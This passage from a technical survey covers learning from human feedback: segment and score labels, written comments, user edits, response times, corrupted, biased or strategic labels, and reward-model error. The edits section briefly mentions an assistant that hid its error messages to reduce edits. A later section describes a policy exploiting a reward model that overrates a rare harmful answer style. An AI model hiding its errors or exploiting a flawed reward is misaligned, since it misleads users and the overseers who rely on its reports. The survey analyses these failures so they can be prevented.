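By this formula, the best segments have partial returns of at most about 1. If labels are scarcer than episodes, somewhat longer segments are better. For a fixed total number of labels, the average loss per episode is smallest with 25 segments, whose partial returns reach 2. In a simulation with nine states, five actions and 30,000 episodes, regret fell steeply as the number of segments rose from 1 to 20.

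When the feedback is a score, dividing the episode into segments hardly affects regret. For known transitions, Du and colleagues prove regret of order SA√(HK) for every number of segments m, and a lower bound of √(SAHK). In a smaller simulation with scores, regret stayed almost constant for small m and fell slightly for large m. The learner needs total rewards to compare policies, and the sum of ten segment scores is as noisy as a single score for the whole episode, because the noise adds up too. A good-or-bad label, however, reduces a total to one bit before the learner sees it, so separate labels preserve information that a single label would lose.

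When the learner receives one score per episode, the new bound is smaller than Efroni and colleagues' by a factor of √H. The learner achieves this by first playing a mix of policies that makes its data informative in every direction.

The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √(SA), or about 6.3 for S = 10 and A = 4, so they don't rule out a gain of that size from using more segments. And the claim that the number of segments doesn't matter holds only if the noise in a score grows with the length of the segment. If a person's scores were equally noisy for short and long segments, ten scores would add up to a noisier total than one score for the whole episode.

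*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends these results to large state spaces where rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. With score feedback and known transitions, the upper and lower bounds are both d√(HK) up to logarithmic factors, which closes the gap for this class of problems. With good-or-bad labels, Liu, Wang and colleagues again find that the exponential factor is unavoidable.

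They also let the learner choose where to cut each episode into segments when collecting good-or-bad labels. Their bound then grows with the square root of a sum over the segments. Each segment adds one over the slope of the logistic curve at its largest possible partial return. Segments of equal length minimise this sum. For H = 100 and r_max = 0.5, ten segments of 10 steps give a sum of 1,500, while one of 28 steps and nine of 8 steps give 1.2 million.

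Clever cutting may still help, because the bound treats every step as if it could earn r_max. A learner that already knew a stretch of the episode earned almost nothing could put all of it into one long segment without reaching the flat part of the curve. Both papers also assume that people judge a segment by its partial return, whereas Knox and colleagues' participants also cared about where it ended.

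### Written comments

A comment such as "too slow, and the playroom was clear" gives a reason for the judgement and suggests an alternative. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, analyse a learner that receives a text after each action and never sees a reward. It starts with a set of hypotheses, each of which describes the task in words, such as "the resident wants the cup quickly and doesn't mind noise". Three assumptions connect the comments to the reward:

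- One hypothesis is correct, and the learner can work out every action's reward under any hypothesis.
- The learner has a verifier, which gives each hypothesis a penalty between 0 and 1 for how badly it fits a comment.
- Averaged over the comments people might write, no hypothesis has a lower penalty than the correct one.

The learner has to interpret comments correctly, but it doesn't have to know how often people write each one. Suppose the resident dislikes slow trips but politely writes "great" after 70% of them. A verifier that takes comments literally assigns an average penalty of 0.7 to the correct hypothesis and 0.3 to the hypothesis that the resident likes slow trips, so more comments make the learner more certain of the wrong hypothesis.

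Xu and colleagues adapt the eluder dimension to measure how much comments help. In their version, the transfer eluder dimension d_T, an action's reward is still uncertain if two hypotheses agree closely enough on the comments about all earlier actions but assign clearly different rewards to that action. If the comments distinguish hypotheses at least as well as rewards would, d_T is no larger than the ordinary eluder dimension.

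It can be exponentially smaller. Suppose the learner has to find a solution with ten steps and has four options for each, which is the same as opening the combination lock of Kausik and colleagues. The regret over K rounds is at most of order

K^(3/4) · (log N)^(1/4) · √d_T,

where N is roughly the number of hypotheses. The last column of the table shows when this bound falls below K, the most the learner can lose, with one hypothesis for each possible solution and without constants and further logarithms.

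| Comment on the solution | d_T, up to a constant | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is correct | 4¹⁰, or about 1 million | 15 trillion |
| Which step is the first mistake | 40 | 22,000 |
| How to correct the first mistake | 10 | 1,400 |
| The whole correct solution | 1 | 14 |

The bound is pessimistic, since a learner told how to correct each first mistake needs at most ten corrections. It grows faster than √K because Xu and colleagues assume so little about the verifier. With a squared-error penalty, the rate improves to √K. Both bounds are for one-step choices, so a complete solution counts as a single action.

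A problem can be easy even when d_T is large. From the comment "always take the hallway", the learner finds out which action is best but learns nothing about the rewards of the others, so d_T can be infinite even though the learner needs only one comment. Xu and colleagues' algorithm, HELiX, therefore chooses optimistically until one action is best under every remaining hypothesis, and then stops exploring.

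Xu and colleagues also tested a version in which a language model proposes the hypotheses and scores the actions. In the games Battleship and Minesweeper, this version earned more reward than the same model acting on a single line of reasoning it generated. They acknowledge that language models may not propose varied enough hypotheses or score actions fairly.

### Edits

Somebody who corrects a draft provides three signals. The corrected text is an example of a good response, it is probably better than the draft, and the number of changes shows how much the draft fell short. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) analyses all three for language models. It treats a response as a single action and defines its cost as the average amount of editing it needs. The learner tries to minimise this cost plus a KL penalty.

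Their main assumption relates edits in opposite directions. Let q(y′ | y) be the probability that a user turns draft y into y′. Then

q(y′ | y) / q(y | y′) = π_η(y′) / π_η(y),

where π_η is the best policy under the penalty. If the best policy gives y′ three times as often as y, users must change y into y′ three times as readily as the reverse. It follows that pairs of drafts and corrections fit the Bradley–Terry model, with η times the difference in cost as the reward difference.

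This assumption restricts which penalty the theory allows. Suppose there are ten possible responses, the reference model gives each equally often, and replacing one with another has an edit cost of 1. The user replaces the draft with the best response half the time, and otherwise with one of the ten at random. The equation then holds only if η is about 4.8, so the theory would not cover any other choice of η.

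Users must also turn any draft into the best response with probability at least γ. One round of editing then reduces the distance between the model's responses and the best policy by at least a fraction γ. A learner that copies the edited texts may never get closer than that, however many edits it collects, and the distance left can be 80% of the original when γ = 0.2. Learning from the draft and edit pairs as comparisons avoids this limit, but it requires more data if the drafts cover good responses poorly or the logistic curve is flat. Learning the cost directly works best if the cost is a simple function and the drafts include the best policy's responses often enough.

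Misra and colleagues tested the first two methods with a language model as the user. A thorough user corrected everything they disliked, and a partial user corrected only some of it. The table shows how much editing the trained models' responses needed, relative to their length, over 200 rounds in which the user was always thorough.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough user's edits | Summaries, partial user's edits | Emails, thorough user's edits | Emails, partial user's edits |
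|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copying the edited texts | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Comparisons (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Bandit choosing among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The results for summaries fit the theory, since copying helped a lot with the thorough user's edits and hardly at all with the partial user's. For emails, comparisons did better with both users. The bandit had the smallest worst-case gap to the best method, 0.159, but combining the objectives gave 0.161, and three runs are too few to tell them apart.

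Misra and colleagues also derive an algorithm with sublinear regret for a learner that starts without a dataset and learns from edits as they arrive. Like the rest of their theory, it covers one-step choices. The regret measures editing work plus the penalty, so a mistake that the user overlooks adds nothing to the regret. A learner that minimises edits could therefore end up like the assistant that hid its error messages.

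### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses this to learn from one-step choices between options whose rewards are linear in d features. In its model, evidence for one option or the other accumulates randomly, with a drift proportional to the difference in reward, and the person chooses when the evidence reaches a threshold on either side. This model gives the same choice probabilities as the Bradley–Terry model, but it also predicts how long each decision takes.

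In this model, if choosing the first option counts as +1 and choosing the second as −1, the average choice divided by the average decision time is proportional to the reward difference. With linear rewards, the learner can therefore estimate the weights by least squares instead of inverting the logistic curve.

The table shows how much this can save. It assumes that an even choice takes 10 seconds on average and that the learner knows the threshold. The last two columns, calculated from the model, give the number of answers needed to measure the reward difference to within 0.1.

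| Reward difference | Average decision time | Answers, using choices only | Answers, using choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 seconds | 510 | 430 |
| 5 | 3.9 seconds | 15,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2.0 seconds | 2.2 million | 2,000 |

Response times add little when the reward difference is small, because the choices already vary enough to be informative. They help more when the difference is large, because the choices are nearly unanimous but the times still differ. With response times, the number of answers needed grows in proportion to the reward difference instead of exponentially.

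These savings depend on the person following the model closely. The measured response time also includes time for reading the options and pressing a button, which the learner has to subtract. If it subtracts half a second too little in the last row, it estimates an average decision time of 2.5 seconds and infers a reward difference of 8 instead of 10, an error that more answers don't correct.

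## Labels that are biased, corrupted or in conflict (from 2023)

Random errors average out as the learner gets more answers, but a constant error in response times does not. Many label errors fall between these extremes. Whether regret can still be sublinear depends mainly on whether the total error grows as fast as the number of episodes.

| Error in the labels | Can regret be sublinear? |
|---|---|
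| Labels flip at random, all at the same known rate | yes, if the rate is below one half |
| An adversary flips at most C labels | yes, if C grows more slowly than K |
| Answer probabilities deviate by at most ω in total | yes, if ω grows more slowly than K |
| An adversary flips a fixed share of labels, or a bias never fades | not in the worst case |
| People answer strategically | not in the worst case, if honesty has to be everyone's best strategy |

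### Random flips

A resident who presses the wrong button in 10% of comparisons gives each answer as often as one who answers at random a fifth of the time, so the hallway again wins 58% of comparisons with the cluttered playroom instead of 60%. A learner that knows the error rate can recover the true figure, since (0.58 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.6. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) applies the same idea to language models, using a training objective that, on average, removes the effect of random flips.

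That method uses a fixed dataset, but the correction also works for a learner that gathers its own data. If labels flip at rate f, the link function σ becomes f + (1 − 2f)σ, which is also a known link function but has a smaller slope. Regret bounds that allow any known link with a minimum slope therefore still hold, with the curvature factor divided by 1 − 2f. The curvature factor grows by a quarter if 10% of labels flip and becomes five times as large if 40% do.

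### A limited number of false labels

An adversary can do more harm with the same number of flips by choosing which labels to flip. Suppose it reverses one in ten comparisons between the hallway and the cluttered playroom, choosing only answers that favour the hallway. The hallway's share falls from 60% to 50%, so the two trips seem equally good. The hallway still loses 55% of its comparisons with the clear playroom, so the playroom now seems better on average, and the robot loses 0.1 in every episode.

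*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) develops methods for fixed datasets in which an adversary has corrupted a fraction of the comparisons. If a learner keeps collecting data and that fraction stays constant, the number of false labels grows in proportion to K, and the regret may too.

Sublinear regret is possible if the number of false labels, C, grows more slowly. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study one-step choices with rewards linear in d features. Their adversary sees both options and the true answer before deciding whether to flip it. They prove dueling regret of order

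κd√K + κdC,

where κ is the curvature factor, and a nearly matching lower bound. Each false label therefore adds at most a fixed amount to the bound, however long the learner continues.

Their method comes from *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), which used numerical rewards. A false label does the most damage when the learner has little information about the options involved, because few other labels contradict it. The learner therefore computes its uncertainty u about the options and gives their label full weight if u is below a threshold t, and a weight of t/u otherwise. Each false label can then shift the estimate by at most about t, so C of them can shift it by at most about Ct. Setting t = √d/C limits the total shift to about √d, which is similar to the shift caused by random noise.

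With reduced weights, the learner also resolves its uncertainty more slowly. By the elliptical potential lemma, the uncertainties in the rounds with reduced weight add up to at most about d/t, or C√d. The loss in each of these rounds is at most about √d times the uncertainty, so together they add at most about dC to the regret. Without weights, C false labels could shift the estimate by about C, and a learner that allowed for this with a wider margin in every round would have a regret bound that grows as C√K.

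For Bradley–Terry answers, Di and colleagues reduce the first term of their bound to dB^(3/2)√K, where B bounds the length of the reward weights. At B = 5, this replaces a factor of 22,000 with about 11. But the second term becomes κdBC, so a false label can still add a great deal of regret when rewards differ widely.

Setting the threshold requires C. If C is unknown, the learner can use √K as a guess. He et al. show that the regret is then of order d√K as long as C is at most √K, but may be linear beyond that. They also prove that every algorithm with near-optimal regret on clean data has this weakness. Tolerating more corruption requires higher regret on clean data, for example K^(3/4) instead of √K.

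*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) extends the method to episodes with many steps. People compare each of the learner's trajectories once with a fixed reference trajectory. The learner tries to maximise the average reward in the worst fraction α of episodes, called the conditional value-at-risk. With α = ½, the playroom policy has a value of 0.4, because the worst half of its trips all go through the clutter. With α = 1, the measure is the ordinary expected reward.

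With known transitions and bounded trajectory rewards, the regret is of order κd√(K/α) + κdC/α. Focusing on the worst tenth of episodes (α = 0.1 instead of 1) multiplies the first term by 3.2 and the second by 10, because an error about a rare bad episode can count ten times as much. In simulations with four kinds of attack, the weights consistently reduced regret.

### Several imperfect sources

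A labeller can also be slightly wrong all the time rather than completely wrong occasionally. Shi and colleagues let M sources compare each of the learner's trajectories with one from the reference policy. The sources may be people, reward models or simple rules. If an ideal labeller would prefer the learner's trajectory with probability 0.6 and a source prefers it with probability 0.65, the source deviates by 0.05 in that episode. The imperfection budget ω limits each source's total deviation over all K episodes, whatever policies the learner plays.

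For known transitions and rewards linear in d features, Shi and colleagues prove regret of order

d√(K/M) + dω.

Averaging M independent labels reduces the random noise by a factor of √M, but it can't remove a bias that all the sources share. With K = 10,000, M = 4 and ω = 50, the bound is 50 + 50 = 100, ignoring d and other constants. With 100 sources instead of four, it would fall only to 60.

They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the larger of √(K/M) and ω, up to constants and logarithms. To see why ω is unavoidable, suppose that one route beats the reference in 50.5% of comparisons and another in 50%, and that all the sources answer by tossing a coin. Their answers deviate by 0.005 whenever the robot takes the better route, which adds up to at most 50 over 10,000 episodes. The robot can't find out which route is better, however many sources there are, because they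 all toss coins. Averaged over the two possibilities, it loses 0.005 in half of the episodes, or 25 in total.

These figures measure lost comparisons rather than lost reward. Shi and colleagues define a policy's value as its probability of beating the reference policy according to the ideal labeller. Regret is the learner's total shortfall from the highest such probability. In the earlier example, where the hallway always scored 0 and the playroom scored 1 or −9, people preferred the playroom trip 55% of the time. With the hallway as the reference, a robot that always chooses the playroom has no regret by this measure, although it loses an average of 1.5 in reward per episode. Sublinear regret by this measure therefore doesn't guarantee sublinear regret in reward.

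The algorithm adapts the weights of He and colleagues to comparisons. In each episode, it goes through four steps:

1. It fits the comparison probabilities to all M labels per episode by weighted least squares. Episodes about which it was very uncertain get less weight, and its margins allow for ω.
2. If the transitions are unknown, it estimates them with similar weights. The labels don't affect the transitions themselves, but they influence which policies the learner plays and therefore which transitions it observes.
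3. It plays the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of its chance of beating the reference.
4. It keeps a random sample of its data, favouring the most informative episodes, so that a few observations can't make the margins unstable.

Shi and colleagues compare this with a learner that pools all the labels as if they all came from the ideal labeller. They state that this learner's regret can be of order min(ω√K, K), which is 5,000 in the example instead of 100. Their proof takes its key lower bound from earlier work on corrupted bandits and cites He and colleagues, but the argument about unweighted regression in that cited work gives C√K as an upper bound.

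A simple calculation supports the warning. Suppose the hallway beats the reference in 50% of comparisons and the cellar in 90%, but all four sources choose the reference whenever the robot has taken the cellar. A common margin for random error after n labels is √(log K/(2n)), where K is the number of episodes, here 10,000. After five trips through the cellar, the robot has 20 unfavourable labels and a margin of 0.48, so it concludes that the cellar is worse than the hallway and never goes back. It loses 0.4 in nearly every episode, or almost 4,000 in total. The sources have used only 4.5 of their budget of 50.

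A learner that knows ω adds ω/n to its margin after n trips on a route. After five trips through the cellar, this adds 10, so the learner can't rule the cellar out yet. After about 55 trips, the sources have used up their budget and have to answer like the ideal labeller. The wider margin also makes the learner slower to drop bad routes. If a route's chance of winning is Δ lower than the best route's, dropping it may take about 2ω/Δ extra trips, each adding Δ to the regret. Together they add about 2ω, however large Δ is. A careful learner's regret therefore contains ω instead of ω√K.

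If transitions are unknown, the bound for linear models becomes

d√(K/M) + ω(d + Hd_P) + H√(d_P³K),

where d_P is the number of transition parameters for each step. More sources don't reduce the last term, because all of them judge the same trajectory and the learner sees each transition only once. For H = 10 and d_P = 5, that term is about 112√K and exceeds the trivial bound of K until K reaches roughly 12,500. The rate √(K/M) + ω in the paper's abstract leaves it out.

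The learner also needs an upper bound on ω. Shi and colleagues suggest √(K/M), which is 50 in the example and doesn't change the order of the regret when the transitions are known. If the true ω exceeds the learner's bound, the theorem guarantees only the trivial bound on regret.

### Permanent bias

If the bias is permanent, the budget ω keeps growing with the number of episodes K. For example, if the four sources deviate by 5 percentage points in every episode, ω is 500 after 10,000 episodes.

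| Episodes | Random error, √(K/4) | Imperfection budget ω | Sum of the two per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 500 | 0.055 |
| 1 million | 500 | 50,000 | 0.0505 |
| 100 million | 5,000 | 5 million | 0.05005 |

The average loss allowed by the bound never falls below 0.05. The lower bound implies that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret against every permanent bias of this size.

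Some permanent biases do no harm. Overrating the clear playroom by 0.3 led the robot to the wrong route, but overrating it by 0.1 would make the playroom policy seem worth only 0.75, still less than the hallway's 0.8. The budget includes the deviations in both cases, so it can't show whether a bias matters.

Biases can also cancel. If two sources overrate a trip by 5 percentage points and two others underrate it by 5, their average is correct. Shi and colleagues' analysis uses the average label, so the danger is biases that the sources share. A company that hires more labellers with the same training and instructions may reduce the noise without reducing the bias.

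### People who disagree

When people want different things, there is no ideal labeller against which to measure bias. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who is answering. They prove that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to pooled comparisons ranks the options by Borda count, their average win rate against all options. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs.

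Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. It can mention the Pell Grant, a form of financial aid for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of its users have high incomes and find this information slightly annoying (a reward of −1), while the others find it useful (a reward of 10). Mentioning the grant has an average reward of 0.2 · 10 − 0.8 · 1 = 1.2. But if all users pick the answer they prefer, 80% of comparisons favor the answer without the grant, and the chatbot learns not to mention it.

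More comparisons can't solve the problem. If the information were worth only 3 to low-income students, the comparisons would have the same answers as before, but mentioning the grant would have an average reward of −0.2. A learner that mentions the grant in a share q of conversations loses 1.2(1 − q) per conversation in the original case and 0.2q when the value is 3. For any q, at least one of these losses is 0.17 or more, so regret in average reward grows linearly in at least one case. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in general that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average reward from such comparisons.

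Pooling still gives the correct ranking if people's deviations from the average reward are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every option. In the grant example, the distributions differ between options because a few people care far more about one option than the rest do.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the loss from aggregation by the distortion, which is the highest average utility a policy could achieve if the learner knew everyone's true utilities, divided by the average utility of the learned policy. If a conversation without the grant information is worth 5 on average, the best policy achieves 6.2, and a learned policy that omits the information has a distortion of 6.2/5 = 1.24. If the distortion stays above 1 as the data grow, regret is linear. The paper assumes that each person's choices are probabilistic, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and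 obtains less pessimistic bounds than the classic results for error-free choices.

A learner can at least detect some disagreement. The method of Siththaranjan and colleagues estimates a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset in which half the labels favored the more helpful answer and half the more harmless one. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, a standard reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher 4% of the time, compared with 25% for one trained on both halves. Judging answers by the low end of their estimated distribution reduced the 25% to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

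### Average, worst-off or personal

Once people disagree, somebody has to decide whose reward the regret should measure. Suppose the three residents Anna, Ben and Carla value the routes as follows:

| Route | Anna | Ben | Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Garden | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cellar | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.43 |

The hallway has the highest average, but the garden is best for whoever is worst off. Personal policies, which give each resident their favourite route, average 0.8. The next table shows the regret per episode against each benchmark, assuming the robot serves the three residents equally often.

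| Robot's behaviour | Average, one policy for all | Worst-off person | Personal policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the hallway | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Always takes the garden | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Picks one of the three at random | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

A robot can have no regret by one measure and linear regret by another. The random choice was the von Neumann winner when the residents picked their higher-ranked route in 80% of comparisons, but it has linear regret by all three measures.

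*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) optimizes for the worst-off group. It proves that a single reward model can't align a language model with diverse preferences, and describes how such a model can fit the majority's preferences and leave out a minority's.

Comparisons alone don't determine who is worst off, though. Adding 1 to all of Ben's rewards changes none of his answers, but it raises the lowest reward on the hallway route from 0 to 0.8 and leaves the lowest on the garden route at 0.5, so the hallway becomes the best route for the worst-off person. The averages of all three routes rise by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that an affine combination of people's rewards, such as the average, is the only kind of aggregation that gives the same best policy for every reward consistent with the answers. A learner that optimizes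 for the worst-off person needs a common zero point, such as a trip that everyone agrees to count as 0.

Personal policies avoid the compromise but leave less data for each person. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and Kong, 2024) describes two ways to reduce this problem: learning features that people share, and grouping people with similar preferences. Even three separate learners can do better than one shared policy. If each serves one resident for K/3 episodes and has regret √(K/3), their total regret is √(3K), or 173 after 10,000 episodes. A robot that always takes the hallway loses 2,000 compared with the best personal policies. This calculation ignores constants and doesn't apply if one trip has to serve everyone.

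### People who answer strategically

When several people influence one policy, a person can benefit from lying about their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count is known to encourage this. Anna, who wants the hallway to win, could falsely claim that she likes the garden least, because the garden is the hallway's strongest rival and her claim would lower its score.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study k labellers who each try to steer the final policy towards their own reward. An algorithm is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. They show that existing methods are not strategyproof, and that a single strategic labeller can make the policy produced by one of them almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the labeller disagrees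 with everyone else and pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. This has a large effect on the policy because no one else expresses a preference about that feature.

But in the worst case, a strategyproof algorithm with k labellers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, however much data it has. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same person or always choose between the same two options. Following one person fails if everyone else wants the opposite, and choosing between two fixed options fails if nobody values either. With three labellers, the policy can lose two thirds of the achievable reward in every episode, so regret grows linearly if the learner keeps using it.

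Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by requiring only that lying bring little benefit, and by restricting the problems they consider. Their algorithm estimates each person's reward weights separately and takes the median for each feature. Suppose the residents' weights for speed are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. If the third resident exaggerates and reports 5, the mean rises from 0.43 to 1.9, but the median stays at 0.5. The algorithm also chooses its policy pessimistically, to allow for errors in the estimates. The theorem assumes that a policy can change the average of each feature independently of the others. Otherwise, somebody might gain by misreporting their weight for one feature to influence another.

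With n comparisons from each of k people, the possible gain from lying is of order √(d/n), and the average reward falls short of the best by order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

omitting factors for how well the data cover the possible policies. The second term grows with the number of people. To keep it as small as the first, each person has to answer about k³ questions, which is 1,000 for ten people and a million for a hundred. The theorem is about a dataset collected in advance, so it bounds the shortfall of one final policy and not the regret during learning.

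Others have proposed changing people's incentives. Park and colleagues, for example, study labellers who report probabilities instead of choices, and use mechanism design, the study of rules that give people a reason to be honest. Some such methods pay people according to their answers, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

### Small reward error, large regret

Even when everyone agrees and answers honestly, a reward model can be accurate on its training data and still lead to a terrible policy. Lukas, a co-author of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), explains how in a summary of the paper. Suppose the garden has a pond that the robot always falls into, for a reward of 0, the lowest possible. Only one in a thousand training trips goes through the garden. The reward model is exact for every other route but assigns the garden a reward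 of 0.9. Its average error on the training trips is only 0.0009, yet the robot chooses the garden every time and earns 0.8 less per trip than it would by taking the hallway.

Lukas, Lang, Forré, Skalse and their co-authors measure regret as how far one final policy falls short of the best policy, divided by the difference between the best and worst policies. In the pond example, regret is 1, the maximum. They call a training distribution safe if every reward model with an average error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit.

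Any distribution that covers every state and action is safe if the average error ε is small enough. But the ε that can be guaranteed safe shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest state-action pair, and this guarantee is provably nearly the best possible. If some action makes up one in a million training examples, the average error may have to be below about one in a million. For a fixed ε, a distribution is unsafe whenever some bad policy uses only states and actions that together make up less than a fraction ε of the data.

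Sometimes no training data distribution is safe. Suppose a chatbot can give a harmful answer in 1,000 different styles, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji. At least one of these styles makes up at most a thousandth of the training data, and a reward model could overrate it with hardly any effect on its average error. A penalty for moving away from a reference model doesn't rule this out, although the harmful style may have to be even rarer in the data.

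These worst-case results show that a reward model with a small average error can still lead to a bad policy, but not that training is likely to produce such a model. Lukas and his co-authors acknowledge that deep learning often does better than the worst case.

The danger is greatest when the learner stops collecting feedback. If the robot keeps asking for comparisons, the first few answers about the garden will correct the overestimate. But if those answers are false, a learner that fully trusts them may keep going into the pond or, if they err in the other direction, never try the garden again.
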